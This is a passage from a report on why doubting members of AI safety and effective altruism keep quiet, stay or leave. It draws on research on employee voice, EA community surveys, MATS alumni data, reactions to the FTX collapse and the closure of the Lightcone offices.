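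The result for managers who planned to leave also seems to contradict the result for union members, who were slightly more likely to speak up if they were thinking of leaving. The surveys may have measured different kinds of voice. Someone planning to leave might readily complain to a union representative but see little point in helping the company improve. If so, a doubter in AI safety who stays silent may have already decided to resign and be waiting for a grant or a lease to end.

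Two studies of hospital nurses that Tangirala and Ramanujam published in 2008 show that whether people speak up depends heavily on their circumstances. In *Exploring Nonlinearity in Employee Voice*, nurses who felt they had either very little or a great deal of control over their work spoke up more than those in between. Perhaps nurses with little control were frustrated enough to speak, and those with a lot expected to be heard. This pattern varied with how strongly the nurses identified with the hospital, so no single figure describes the effect of identification on speaking up.

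Their other study, *Employee Silence on Critical Work Issues*, asked nurses about concerns they had deliberately kept to themselves. Nurses who identified with their workgroup kept quiet less often, and the difference was larger in groups that considered decisions at work fair. Attachment to a group thus seems to encourage speaking up more strongly when people trust how the group handles disagreement.

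### When a loyal doubter should speak

A simple formula, which does not come from any of these studies, can show why attachment might encourage voice in one group and not in another. Let H be the harm that a doubter thinks a problem is doing to her group, and p the chance that speaking up would fix it. Let S be how much she values her standing in the group, and r the chance that speaking up would cost her that standing. A strong identifier presumably cares more about both the group and her place in it, so i, the strength of her identification, multiplies both. Let c be the effort and awkwardness of speaking, which she would feel however attached she was. She speaks up when

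i × (pH − rS) > c.

Suppose H is 10, S is 8 and c is 1, and she has a 20% chance of fixing the problem and a 10% chance of losing her standing. Then pH is 2 and rS is 0.8, a difference of 1.2. If i is 1, she speaks, because 1.2 is more than c. If i is 0.5, the difference is worth only 0.6 to her, so she doesn't care enough to go to the trouble and stays silent. In this group, people speak up more when they are more attached.

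If the chance of losing her standing rises to 40%, rS becomes 3.2, which is more than 2, so she stays silent however strongly she identifies, and stronger attachment only gives her more to fear. A study that mixed tolerant and intolerant groups could therefore find a weak average effect of identification on voice, even if the effect was strong in the tolerant groups.

So we should expect a loyal doubter to speak when she sees the problem as a serious threat to the group's purpose, when somebody will listen and can act, and when she expects to remain a member in good standing. A good offer elsewhere also helps, because her standing in this group then matters less to her. This would explain why Rusbult and colleagues found more voice among people with good alternatives. The formula leaves out people who speak from a sense of duty even when they expect to fail and suffer for it.

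### Doubts about the strategy

A researcher who thinks her company is increasing the risk from AI can easily see this as a threat to the group's purpose, since she and her colleagues all joined to reduce that risk. She can therefore present her criticism as a defence of what they all believe.

Groups may also tolerate her kind of criticism fairly well. In *Social Identity and Dissent*, experiments with left-leaning and right-leaning Israelis showed that strong identifiers were more willing to break their own side's norms when this took them further from the other side. Participants punished members more harshly when their deviation brought them closer to the other side. If safety staff see the other side as people who want to build AI with few precautions, a colleague who demands more caution is moving away from that side.

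She is more likely to have trouble finding a listener who can act. Her teammates may agree with her but have no say in the company's strategy, while the executives who do must also think about investors and competitors. She may get a long and friendly hearing and change nothing, as George Ball did over Vietnam. If she learns from this that p is close to zero, the formula predicts that she will stop speaking. Under the normative conflict model, she has little reason to be content with silence, so she might then leave.

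Loyal doubters could lose patience sooner if their employer breaks a promise. *The Impact of Psychological Contract Violations on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (1999), a study of more than 800 managers, linked employers' broken promises to more exit, voice and neglect, and to less loyalty, meaning patient waiting. A safety researcher who joined a company because of its public commitments might wait patiently through several decisions she disliked, then stop waiting when the company dropped one of those commitments.

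### Doubts about the risk

The Berkeley researcher, who now thinks catastrophe is unlikely, has a harder case to make, because the field exists to reduce that risk. If she is right, the group's members are wasting their careers, and they may hear this as an insult rather than a warning. They will probably listen, because they enjoy arguing about the subject, but to act on what she says they would have to find other jobs.

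She may also sound like an outsider, because her conclusion brings her closer to the many people outside the field who have long dismissed the danger. In the Israeli experiments, this kind of deviation drew the heavier penalties, especially from people who identified strongly with their group, and the penalties grew as members moved further from the group's norm. Political camps in Israel are more hostile to each other than AI safety researchers are to their sceptics, so her friends' reaction would probably be milder.

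Research reviewed in *Redefining Loyalty* suggests that groups are most likely to reject deviant members when the members' behaviour seems selfish or at odds with the group's values, or when the group feels insecure about its standing. A doubter who is also applying for well-paid software jobs might look selfish. People in AI safety probably feel more secure now than when most academics considered the subject fringe, so they may have become more relaxed about doubt. They could still react defensively if critics began to quote one of their own researchers against them.

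Identifying with effective altruism could make it easier for a doubter to speak up. If the risk from AI is small, money spent on it could save more lives elsewhere, so she can present her doubt as a service to the movement. Someone who identifies only with AI safety has no broader purpose to appeal to. Rationalists could make a similar argument, since their shared ideal is to hold accurate beliefs. The success of either argument would depend on whether listeners care more about the general principle or their chosen cause.

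The strategy doubter seems more likely to speak up and then leave, while the risk doubter seems more likely to stay silent or leave with a polite excuse. This is a prediction from studies of students, cadets, nurses and restaurant managers.

### What a community of critics rewards

Effective altruists and rationalists both admire people who find mistakes. A junior researcher who writes a careful objection to a well-known forecast can gain readers and perhaps a job offer. But by Packer's definitions, someone who criticises because the group expects it is conforming. The community could therefore produce a lot of criticism while its members still found some doubts too risky to express.

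Whether loyal doubters speak up may depend on what their colleagues would have to do if the doubters were right. If a researcher argues that the chance of catastrophe is 10% rather than 50%, her colleagues can agree and continue their work. If she argues that it is one in a million, many of them would have to reconsider their careers if they agreed. Both are arguments about a probability, and they seem equally acceptable under the community's norms.

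*Whether groups value agreement or dissent depends on the strength of consensus* distinguishes between breaking a norm and disagreeing over a specific decision, which may help here. Research on norms suggests that groups penalise dissenters more as consensus grows, but the paper's author did not expect this to apply when a group is weighing contributions to a specific decision. Choosing which project to fund is such a decision. Doubting whether the whole field is needed comes closer to breaking a norm, even when the doubter raises it in the same meeting and tone.

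A doubter who speaks up could be penalised even if nobody is rude to her. Her colleagues might debate her politely and consider themselves open-minded, then forget to ask her to review their next paper. Or they might come to treat her as the office sceptic, whose objections everybody can predict. An established researcher, at least, might face no penalty, given how much the experts FAR.AI interviewed disagreed.

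Some people who criticised EA after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed did so anonymously, which suggests that they expected to suffer for it. A researcher could compare how often writers hide their names when they question the danger from AI with how often they do so when they question a grantmaker's methods. If anonymity is more common when they question the danger, they presumably expect that criticism to harm them more. This comparison would measure writers' fears, which might be exaggerated, and would miss everyone who decided not to write at all.

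### How to measure silence

Silence is hard to study because people who hide their disagreement behave much like people who agree. Both go to meetings, finish their projects and write nothing critical. A doubter may also have used voice by telling her manager in private, without anyone else knowing. Counting public objections would therefore mistake silent doubters for people who agree, and private objectors for people who stayed silent.

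An anonymous survey could ask AI safety staff how likely they think a catastrophe is, whether they believe their employer's strategy reduces the danger, and whom they have told about any doubts. The silent doubters would be those who reported a serious doubt but had told nobody at work. The survey should also ask whom they could tell, to distinguish people who trust their manager but haven't got round to raising the doubt from people who can think of nobody safe to tell.

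Anonymity is hard to guarantee in a small field. A respondent who gives her job title, city and start year may be identifiable to anyone who knows the organisation. The survey would be more credible if an outsider ran it, asked for few personal details and published no results for small teams.

Randomised response offers stronger protection. Each person privately tosses a coin before answering whether they are hiding a serious doubt. Those who get heads say yes whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. Nobody can tell what any individual's "yes" means, but the share of silent doubters, s, can still be worked out from the share who say yes, y:

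y = 0.5 + 0.5s, so s = 2y − 1.

If 58% of 200 respondents said yes, the estimate would be 16%, but the coin adds so much noise that the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 30%. If the same respondents answered a direct question honestly, the interval would be about 11% to 21%. The method is worth the loss of precision only if many people would otherwise lie, and AI safety may have too few staff for a precise estimate.

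In another design, a researcher could randomly assign half of a sample to give a signed estimate of the risk and the other half to give an anonymous one. If 20% of the anonymous group but only 5% of the signed group gave a very low figure, roughly 15% of the sample would probably hide their view when their names were attached. The researcher could estimate this without asking anyone to admit to hiding a view.

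Exit interviews could show how long people kept quiet before they left. But employers usually conduct them, and someone who needs a reference has good reason to say she just wants a change. An independent interviewer could ask her some months later when she first had doubts, when she first told a friend, and when she first told someone who could act on them. If she began to doubt in 2023, told a housemate in 2024 and told her manager only when she resigned in 2026, she went three years without telling anyone who could act on her doubts.

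Such interviews would miss people who are still in their jobs, including those who kept quiet until their doubts faded. A researcher could include them by surveying the same staff every six months, using codes instead of names, and recording who later left. Measuring identification and switching costs at the start would show whether the most attached doubters spoke up sooner than the rest or only stayed longer. The repeated questions might change the answers, since asking people twice a year whether they still believe in their work may make them think about it more.

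## What surveys of effective altruists show about dissatisfied members who stay

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI safety staff repeatedly about their doubts, but effective altruists have answered surveys about their movement in most years since 2014. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2024*, people who joined long ago were less happy with the community than newcomers but were just as likely to expect to stay. Loyalty would produce this pattern, but so would several other things.

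### Who answers the survey

The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, compared with 3,567 in 2022. Their average age was 32, about 69% were men, and more than half worked full-time. Nobody knows how many effective altruists there are or what they are like as a whole, so Rethink Priorities can't check whether its respondents are typical. It suspects that less engaged members are less likely to answer.

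People who have left are even harder to reach. Rethink Priorities can track some respondents between surveys by their email address or account. About 3,200 people gave enough information for this in 2022, but only about 730 of them (23%) appeared in the 2024 data. The other 77% may have left the movement, or they may have ignored the survey or used a new address, and the results would look much the same either way.

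### Less satisfied, but no more likely to leave

In 2024, respondents rated their satisfaction with the EA community at 7.11 out of 10 on average. Satisfaction was generally higher among more recent joiners. People who had become involved before 2010 averaged 6.25, and those who had joined in 2024 averaged 7.55.

Rethink Priorities also asked how likely people were to be involved in three years, assuming the community still existed in roughly its current form. Of those who answered, 85.9% thought they probably would be, 9.4% thought the chances were about even, and 4.7% thought it unlikely. The answers hardly differed by when people had joined. In 2022, early joiners had seemed somewhat more likely to expect to stay than people who had joined that year.

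In the survey, early joiners who remained were less satisfied than newcomers, so some people must have stayed in spite of low satisfaction. If unhappy members simply left, the remaining early joiners should look happier than newcomers. For example, if 100 people join in the same year, and half rate their satisfaction at 8 and half at 5, their average is 6.5. If 30 of the unhappy members and 10 of the happy ones leave over the next decade, the 60 who remain have an average of 7, although nobody's rating has changed.

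Many unhappy early joiners may have left while those who stayed grew steadily less happy, and the survey would show only the drop in satisfaction among those who stayed. Rethink Priorities' figure of 6.25 probably overstates how satisfied everyone who joined before 2010 would be today, since it leaves out those who were unhappy enough to quit.

People who have been in a movement for 15 years are also unusual, because most of those who leave easily have already left. Some who remain may be loyal, and others may be stubborn or have nowhere better to go. A newcomer who becomes equally dissatisfied might not stay.

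### Other explanations for the pattern

People who sought out a tiny movement before 2010 may have been harder to please from the start than those who later found it through a podcast. Many early joiners also arrived when it was mostly about global poverty, and may dislike what it has become. Rethink Priorities' researchers have acknowledged that one year's results cannot rule out a permanent difference between early and late joiners. To do so, they would need to follow the same people over time to see whether their satisfaction fell.

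Age could explain part of the link between more years in the movement and lower satisfaction, because older respondents tended to be less satisfied. But in the 2020 survey, the link held even among people of the same age. Age, time in the movement and year of joining are hard to separate completely, because two of the dates involved are usually enough to work out the third.

There were also few very early joiners, which Rethink Priorities gave as a possible reason why the pattern was less clear for this group in 2022. The group's answers in 2024 varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 2.29 points. If only 30 of them replied, the margin of error on their average would be about 0.8 points, so the true figure could be as high as 7.1. That would still be below the average for people who joined in 2024, but the gap would be much less striking.

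"Dissatisfied" may also be too strong a word, since 6.25 is above the midpoint of the 1-to-10 scale. Someone who rates a community at 6 may have no reason to leave it, especially if no other movement does the same thing or, in Hirschman's terms, the alternatives are worse.

The answers on staying could be unreliable because respondents aren't held to them. "Involved" could mean running an organisation or reading a newsletter, and a respondent might easily promise the second. About 84% of respondents in 2022 expected to be involved three years later, but Rethink Priorities could find fewer than a quarter of those it tried to trace after two years. Most of this difference may be due to people skipping the survey, but nobody can say how much. Rethink Priorities could check whether people who expected to leave were harder to find than people who expected to stay.

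Answers to the question about staying differed between some groups. On its 7-point scale, highly engaged respondents scored 5.71 and less engaged ones 5.27, and men scored slightly higher than other respondents. So even if nearly everyone gives a high answer, a large difference between early and late joiners in how keen they were to leave should have been visible.

### Attachment or switching costs

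If many early joiners really have become less satisfied but intend to stay, they might be attached to the movement, or they might have a lot to lose by leaving. Someone who has been involved for 15 years has had time to build a career and a circle of friends there. In 2024, 42% of highly engaged respondents said their main way of doing good was working full-time on a cause, compared with 12% of less engaged respondents, so leaving could put a highly engaged member's job at risk.

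The 2020 survey included two questions that come closer to measuring attachment. About 62% of respondents agreed that they felt part of the EA community, and 63% agreed that it helped them have more impact. Both answers were more closely related to engagement than to satisfaction. So people can apparently feel part of the movement without being especially pleased with it, as Hirschman's idea of loyalty requires.

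Respondents in 2020 also rated how various factors had affected their likelihood of staying engaged over the previous year. Personal contact with other effective altruists was the only factor that a majority said had made any difference, and its effect was mostly positive. This fits the evidence on friendships and job embeddedness, but the category covers everything from a close friend to a useful conversation at a conference. People whom personal contact had driven away were also unlikely to take the survey.

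Rethink Priorities could test for loyalty by comparing respondents who felt part of the community with those who did not, among those who rated it 5 or 6 out of 10. It would also need to ask about their friends, housing and income.

### Views on AI risk

In 2024, respondents who gave AI risk a higher priority tended to be more satisfied with the community. Of all the causes in the survey, AI risk and building the EA movement had the strongest relationships with satisfaction. But the priority respondents gave AI risk had little relationship to whether they expected to stay. Those who gave it the lowest ratings were slightly less likely to expect to stay, and there was little difference among the rest.

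People who care less about AI risk seem to like the community less but to be almost as determined to stay. They may be loyal members who think the movement has taken a wrong turn, or they could have other reasons to belong, such as an interest in malaria or factory farming. Rethink Priorities suggests that the result on satisfaction could arise because some people give low ratings to everything.

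The results for 2022 were different. Rethink Priorities scored people by how much more they prioritised longtermist causes, such as AI risk and pandemics, than causes such as global poverty and mental health. People with higher scores tended to be more satisfied (a correlation of 0.25) and more likely to expect to stay (0.29). The score accounted for about 8% of the variation in answers about staying, and the relationship held after controlling for engagement, age and other factors.

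The two years are hard to compare because the 2022 score combined eight causes, while the 2024 analysis treated each one separately. A person who rates AI risk and global poverty equally highly would get a middling score on the 2022 measure but count among the strongest supporters of AI work in 2024. The change could also be real. If members who disliked the focus on AI left between the two surveys, those who remained would be the ones willing to put up with it, which would partly explain why the relationship was flat in 2024.

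Neither result is strong evidence about the Berkeley researcher who has stopped believing that catastrophe is likely. Most respondents who give AI a low priority have probably not changed their minds about it, and few of them depend on it for a living. If she came to resemble them, she would like the community a little less but still expect to belong to it. She could also remain in the community after leaving AI safety to work on malaria.

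### Members' reactions after FTX

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 gave many effective altruists the same reason to be dissatisfied. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 people who answered questions about the collapse that December. They rated their satisfaction about half a point lower than they remembered it being at the start of November. About 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, and 38% said they were less likely to associate with EA publicly.

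In the survey, 58% said the crisis had given them concerns about the organisations that run the movement, and 55% about its community and norms, but only 25% had new concerns about its principles. This offers another explanation for why dissatisfied members stay. Someone who dislikes the leaders but believes in the principles may stay for the principles, without feeling attached to the people.

The most engaged members were more worried than others about the organisations and their leaders, yet seemed slightly less likely to want the community to look very different. Overall, 39% wanted it to look very different and 42% did not. Hirschman expected attached members to press for reform. These members seem to have noticed the faults, but they may have wanted to replace only a few people, or had jobs that a thorough reform would threaten. Agreeing with a survey statement is also a very weak way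 to press for reform.

Rethink Priorities warned that the crisis could have biased the sample in either direction. Upset members might have been more eager to answer, or they might have ignored the survey or left the community.

A year later, between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, it surveyed 398 people. Average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 shortly after the collapse. About 39% said they had become less engaged over the past year, and 29% more engaged. The table shows what respondents said they had stopped doing.

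| Change in behaviour | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Stopped saying "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects | 31% |
| Stopped promoting EA for a time | 15% |
| Stopped using online EA spaces | 6.8% |
| Stopped promoting EA permanently | 6.3% |
| Stopped attending EA events | 5.5% |
| Stopped working on any EA project | 4.3% |
| Stopped donating to EA projects | 2.5% |

About seven times as many people had stopped using the name "EA" as had stopped working on EA projects. Dropping the name does not seem to have been a step towards leaving. Most of the other changes were common only among people whose satisfaction was below the midpoint of the scale, but people at all levels of satisfaction had dropped the name. Those who had dropped it were, if anything, less likely to have made the more drastic changes. Many probably thought the name had become a liability and that they could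 do the same work better without it.

The 4.3% who had stopped working on EA projects amount to about 17 people. Respondents who had never worked on such a project could not stop, so the rate among those who had worked on one would be higher. If half the sample had been working on one, the rate would be 8.6%. Rethink Priorities also cautioned that people who had drastically cut their involvement would be much less likely to answer, which would make all of these figures too low.

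Donation and pledge records suggest a larger retreat than the survey does. By September 2023, the number of people donating each month through EA Funds, which funds projects in the movement, was about 20% lower than a year earlier. New pledges to give away part of one's income through Giving What We Can, a movement organisation, had fallen by about 70%. These figures don't separate members who left from new people who never joined, and some donors may have given elsewhere. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs many of the movement's events and programmes, reports that engagement with its work fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20% to 25% in 2025.

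The 2023–24 survey also showed that people may misremember how dissatisfied they were. Respondents whom Rethink Priorities could match to their earlier answers had rated their satisfaction at 7.4 shortly after the collapse, but a year later they recalled it as 6.9. They may have been thinking of a low point some months after the collapse, when more had come out about the scandal. Either way, someone who resigns from an AI safety job and describes years of growing doubt could easily get the dates wrong.

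### Surveys closer to AI safety staff

All of these questions are about community membership, so they provide little evidence of how long people stay in AI safety jobs. In the EA Survey, a researcher who left an AI company but remained an effective altruist would count as having stayed, while one who dropped the label but kept her job might not respond at all.

The EA Survey includes many people whose jobs are tied to the movement. In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, one of the survey's researchers mentions more than 500 respondents who worked for an EA organisation and more than 800 who were doing direct work on a cause. Within these groups, Rethink Priorities could compare satisfaction with the intention to stay, though only some of the members work on AI.

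Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report on about 125 alignment researchers, a group closer to the people this report concerns than effective altruists in general. Respondents worked at organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, and 18% helped to lead an alignment organisation. Although they worked in the field, they generally did not believe that current research was on track to solve alignment.

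However, it's possible that few of them were doubters. Someone who thinks a fire brigade is too small to put out a fire has a good reason to join it. The survey covered demographics, personality, values and opinions about alignment, so it can't show how many respondents were thinking of leaving.

Berg and colleagues' findings could help explain why dissatisfied members stay and keep quiet. They asked people for their own views and then for their guesses about the community's views. Most respondents did not expect human-level AI within five years, but they thought that most of their colleagues did. They also wrongly expected others to see safety research and work on AI capabilities as incompatible. A researcher might therefore have kept quiet about a view that most of her colleagues shared because she thought they disagreed with her. Respondents did judge accurately which research directions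 others found promising. The researchers recruited nearly all respondents through a post on LessWrong, so the survey probably left out people with weak ties to the rationalist community.

A small survey in 2026 asked about leaving more directly than the others did. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, Greenberg describes a survey of people working on existential risks, animal welfare and building the EA movement. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Among respondents, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving because of the psychological strain of the work, 59% had experienced burnout, and 68% had trouble switching off after work.

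The 45% figure can be consistent with the EA Survey, in which fewer than 5% thought they would probably be gone in three years. People who consider leaving may not expect to do it, others may only cut back, and some may quit an exhausting job but stay in the movement. The 45% also comes from so few respondents that its margin of error is roughly 9 to 13 percentage points, even if the sample was typical.

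These people were still doing the work when they answered, so the survey shows that many had thought about doing less of it and carried on, but not that they doubted the work itself. Someone can be worn out because she believes that everything depends on her, and she may feel too guilty to stop. In the survey, 56% reported guilt connected with their work. Guilt about abandoning a cause could keep someone in a job as effectively as affection for colleagues, but the guilt should weaken once she stops believing in the cause.

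*What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a post from August 2026, describes someone whose close ties may have helped drive them out. They came to a summer residency in the Bay Area already well connected in AI safety and fairly sure they would make a major life change to work in it. They burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional career, and gave up some of the AI safety work they had been doing. The writer did not think workload alone explained this. The person already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and people there talked about AI at lunch, at home and at parties. If this is common, a dense social circle could make some people leave sooner, partly offsetting any delay it causes in others.

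The same post argues that the field is good at counting people who enter but poor at noticing what happens to them afterwards. The best-known figures on who remains come from MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 78% of the 72 who replied were working on alignment, either at an organisation or independently. Those 72 were only 46% of the alumni, so the true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them did.

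MATS has since reported that about 80% of its alumni work directly on AI safety or security. A further survey in 2025 had 123 respondents, but *Where do MATS alumni go?* cautions that they were mostly engaged and successful alumni. People who had left the field in disappointment would have had little reason to respond. These figures also count alumni who have doubts but still hold alignment jobs as people the programme has kept in the field.

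## The arguments over identity after the collapse of FTX

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the exchange FTX, was probably the best-known effective altruist, and he said he wanted to give away billions of dollars a year. FTX collapsed that November. Bankman-Fried had misappropriated billions of dollars from customers and defrauded investors of more than $1.7 billion, according to *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

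Effective altruists lost money as well as standing in the collapse. Bankman-Fried's charitable FTX Future Fund had promised grants to many people in the movement. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund's team resigned within days, writing in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of these grants. *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX* (2023), an essay by a disillusioned member, estimates that between 200 and 800 effective altruists lost jobs or savings or were badly embarrassed, for instance because grants they had recommended fell through.

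Hirschman mostly wrote about gradual decline, which loyal members can fail to notice. The collapse of FTX made the problem obvious to everyone in the movement, but the fraud gave nobody a new reason to think that AI was less dangerous. An AI safety researcher could be furious with the movement's leaders and still believe in the danger of AI.

### Warnings before the collapse

Some people, including Carla Zoe Cremer, a doctoral student at Oxford, had complained about the movement's leadership well before FTX failed. According to *The good delusion* (2022), the German magazine *Stern* introduced its readers to effective altruism in 2017 through an article about her. Yet in *How effective altruists ignored risk*, an essay for Vox, Cremer (2023) writes that she had always refused to call herself an effective altruist.

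In 2021 Cremer and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote a paper criticising the methods of existential risk research. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), Cremer reports that some senior scholars tried to stop them publishing it, largely for fear of offending funders. The pair lost friends, collaborators and mentors. About 20 people reviewed the paper, and Cremer thought the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with EA.

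This fits the experiments in which people who thought of themselves as group members stayed committed to a failing project for longer. But Cremer judged the reviewers' identification herself, probably knowing what they had said about her work. One commenter thought the paper tried to cover too much and argued its points poorly, which could also explain some of the hostility.

Funders denied that they would punish the pair. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, offered to help fund more criticism of this kind, and a commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had warned the pair about angry funders did not speak for the organization. The danger may have been smaller than people believed, but fear of it kept some of them quiet. Cremer received about a dozen private messages from effective altruists who thanked her or admitted that they had been afraid to speak, including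 one who said they had been "too cowardly" to post in public.

In February 2022 Cremer proposed reforms to MacAskill, including conflict-of-interest reporting, incentives for whistleblowers and democratic control of grants. She spent an hour in his office arguing for some of them. As she tells it, effective altruists left 253 comments on the paper she wrote with Kemp and ran an essay contest for criticism of the movement, but changed nothing important.

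Cremer believes her reforms would probably have limited the movement's exposure to FTX. This is hard to judge, because she had warned about concentrated power, not about fraud at a particular company. She also concedes that the energy company Enron had extensive conflict-of-interest reporting, which its staff thoroughly evaded.

In 2019 someone leaked her a draft system from the Centre for Effective Altruism for scoring people by their expected value to the movement. People who worked on global poverty or climate change got low scores, while those who worked on AI or for EA organisations got the highest. Its creator told her that the centre had discarded it. But if influential members thought this way, a researcher who left AI safety to work on malaria could lose standing while remaining an effective altruist.

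Cremer's ideas gained support after FTX collapsed, when it was too late to apply them there. *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows* recommended adopting her proposals. A member who shared her essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk*, on the movement's forum was upset by the messages from frightened members and hoped the movement would learn from them, but also noticed "a few more potshots" on a second reading.

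### Anonymous reformers

In January 2023, about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, anonymously published *Doing EA Better*, a critique of the movement more than 20,000 words long. Some of them had been worried since 2017. Each had arrived at most of the criticisms alone and learned only through private conversations that others agreed. They had written most of the post before FTX collapsed, and released it when they thought people were most likely to take it seriously.

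They said they wrote "out of love for the community" and wanted to change the movement, which makes them resemble Hirschman's loyal members. But some of them had apparently kept their worries fairly private for about five years. The collapse of FTX raised the chance that criticism would lead to a repair. Under the formula for when a loyal doubter speaks up, that could make them speak even if their attachment had not weakened.

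In their view, effective altruists welcome shallow criticism, such as an argument that a project deserves a 12% higher rating, but resist deep criticism, which questions the movement's basic approach or its leading figures. They think this is partly because deep criticism implies that people may have put years of work, and part of their identity, into a mistake. They give the example of an entry to a 2022 criticism contest that warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career, and the entry won nothing. The Berkeley researcher's claim that catastrophe is unlikely would also be a deep criticism.

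The reformers, who called themselves ConcernedEAs, hid their names mainly because they depended on grants. They thought funders were sincere in promising not to hold criticism against applicants, but found the promise hard to trust when they looked at who got funding. They planned to stay anonymous until someone made a sacrifice to show that critics would be safe.

The critics' anonymity also weakened their position, because leaders could not tell what they would lose if the critics left. When one sceptic asked for a good example of a deep criticism that the movement had ignored, the group replied that there are few examples because people are afraid to publish such criticism. That may well be true, but it makes the claim very hard to test.

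### Dropping the label or leaving the circle

Other members wanted to keep the movement's aims but stop belonging to it. *The ones that walk away* (2023) is a fictional dialogue between two friends who disagree about leaving. Alice has lost faith in the community and no longer wants to identify with it. She expects to avoid its events, but she still thinks its main causes are important and would happily work for some of its organisations. Bob asks why she would leave when she still holds the moral and intellectual commitments that define effective altruism.

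Alice answers that belonging distorts her judgement. When people criticise the movement, she gets upset and defends people and arguments that she would not otherwise defend. Bob objects that this would be a reason not to identify with any group, and she accepts that. He suggests that she will do less good if she stops meeting other members, since he has learned a lot from them. Alice says this sounds like a church telling people that they will fail God if they attend less often, but she admits that Bob could still be right.

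Bob also believes in reform. He thinks FTX destroyed a naive faith that the movement could not go badly wrong, and that a few people can have a real effect on such a small community. Hirschman made much the same case for staying. Alice likes the idea of reform but wants to start over.

Alice's attachment had made her a defender rather than the critic Hirschman hoped attachment would produce. If her experience is common, a doubter might have to loosen her ties before she can judge her own work fairly, even if she ends up keeping the job. The dialogue also pokes fun at people who leave, since they can rationalise their choice as easily as people who stay. Alice suggests that leaving might even increase the good she does, but where her reason should be, the text has only "post-hoc rationalization" in brackets.

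Some effective altruists thought the movement had never needed to be an identity. They saw effective altruism as a question about how to do the most good, which anyone can ask without joining anything. *You can just leave EA* similarly argues that people who would drop a friend for giving up the label were never good friends. Bob would answer that the movement did begin with individuals who read a book and donated some money, but that it outgrew this because people can do more good through organisations and by learning from one another.

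*Thoughts on EA, post-FTX* comes closer to Alice's position. Its writer still valued the movement's goals, its work and their friends in it, but had lost all enthusiasm for the movement itself. They opposed renaming it because they thought a new name would be deceptive and would do nothing about reckless behaviour. They wanted the movement to be more professional and less like a community, partly because members had trusted Bankman-Fried too much as "one of us".

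The writer expected many people to promote causes such as AI safety directly instead. This might give them a chance to reset their culture, but the writer warned that an AI safety community founded by effective altruists could easily develop the same problems. Loyalty might also survive the move if the same friends kept working together under another name, because a doubter would still have to leave them.

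A Rethink Priorities researcher disputed the essay's claim that the movement's reputation had collapsed. They had seen little evidence that large numbers of people were leaving, and surveys had found only a fairly small fall in morale, although the researcher later published data showing a clear deterioration on several measures. The researcher also mentioned a possible survey of people who had dropped out, most likely reached through members who knew them. It could have settled part of the argument, but Rethink Priorities had not had the staff or money to run it.

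### The case for staying

Most of those who defended staying appealed to the movement's principles rather than to loyalty. The New Republic reported in November 2022 that MacAskill had said that, if the allegations were true, Bankman-Fried had betrayed him and the communities Bankman-Fried belonged to. MacAskill also posted passages from his book against doing harm for the greater good. If Bankman-Fried had broken the movement's principles, members who believed in those principles had no reason to abandon them.

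A year later, Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism told the New Statesman (2023) that most members were setting their outrage aside because "all these important problems in the world are still there". Such commitment to a cause would not keep the Berkeley researcher in AI safety, because she no longer thinks the problem is so important.

For some members, staying was uncomfortable. A volunteer organiser in London wrote *Why I'm still going out to bat for the EA movement post-FTX* to manage their anxiety about representing the movement as Bankman-Fried's trial approached in October 2023, and carried on organising. A volunteer has no salary to protect, so attachment or belief in the cause is a likelier reason for staying than money, though the organiser may also have had friends to lose. *EA is good actually*, by someone who committed to the movement after the scandal, argues that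 every community has some bad actors and that this one is unusually willing to remove them.

Members also disagreed about how much blame the movement deserved. One compared effective altruists to people who lend a car to someone who then uses it to escape from a robbery, since they had misjudged his character but had not committed the crime. Another replied that effective altruists were roughly one in a million people (10,000 out of 10 billion) but accounted for one of the ten worst frauds in history. By this reasoning, they were 100,000 times more likely than average to produce such a fraud.

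The calculation is less damning than it looks, because nearly everyone who commits a huge fraud belongs to some small group, and any such group would look terrible if somebody did the same calculation after the fraud came to light. A better reason to blame the movement is that its members supplied much of the early money and staff for Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda.

Some people compared the movement with the alternatives. One commenter on *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX* recalled that animal rights groups had serious problems before effective altruists got involved, and argued that the replacements people imagine for EA look better mainly because they don't exist. A dissatisfied member who accepts this argument might stay for lack of a better alternative.

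### The closure of the Lightcone offices

Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, opened a shared office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related projects. In all, 500 to 600 people used it. The offices cost about $110,000 a month, including $35,000 for food and drink. On 26 January 2023 Lightcone's staff told users that the offices would close in March. Habryka and Pace later published the internal messages that explained why, in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023).

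Oliver Habryka, who led Lightcone, had spent almost a decade building the community. He had valued Lightcone's offices because he thought the people in and around them were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had doubted this "for a while, even before FTX". The collapse then greatly reduced his trust in the community, and by January he thought there was a serious chance that helping it grow was harmful.

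In October 2022, the month before the collapse, Habryka wrote a list of worries that supports this account. He thought much alignment research was hard to distinguish from work that made AI more powerful, and that people worried about AI had done a great deal to speed up its development. He wanted the community to try to delay it, even if this meant conflict with AI companies. Several influential people had asked him to delete or moderate posts on LessWrong, including some that argued OpenAI did not take alignment seriously. He feared much of his work in recent years had been bad for the world.

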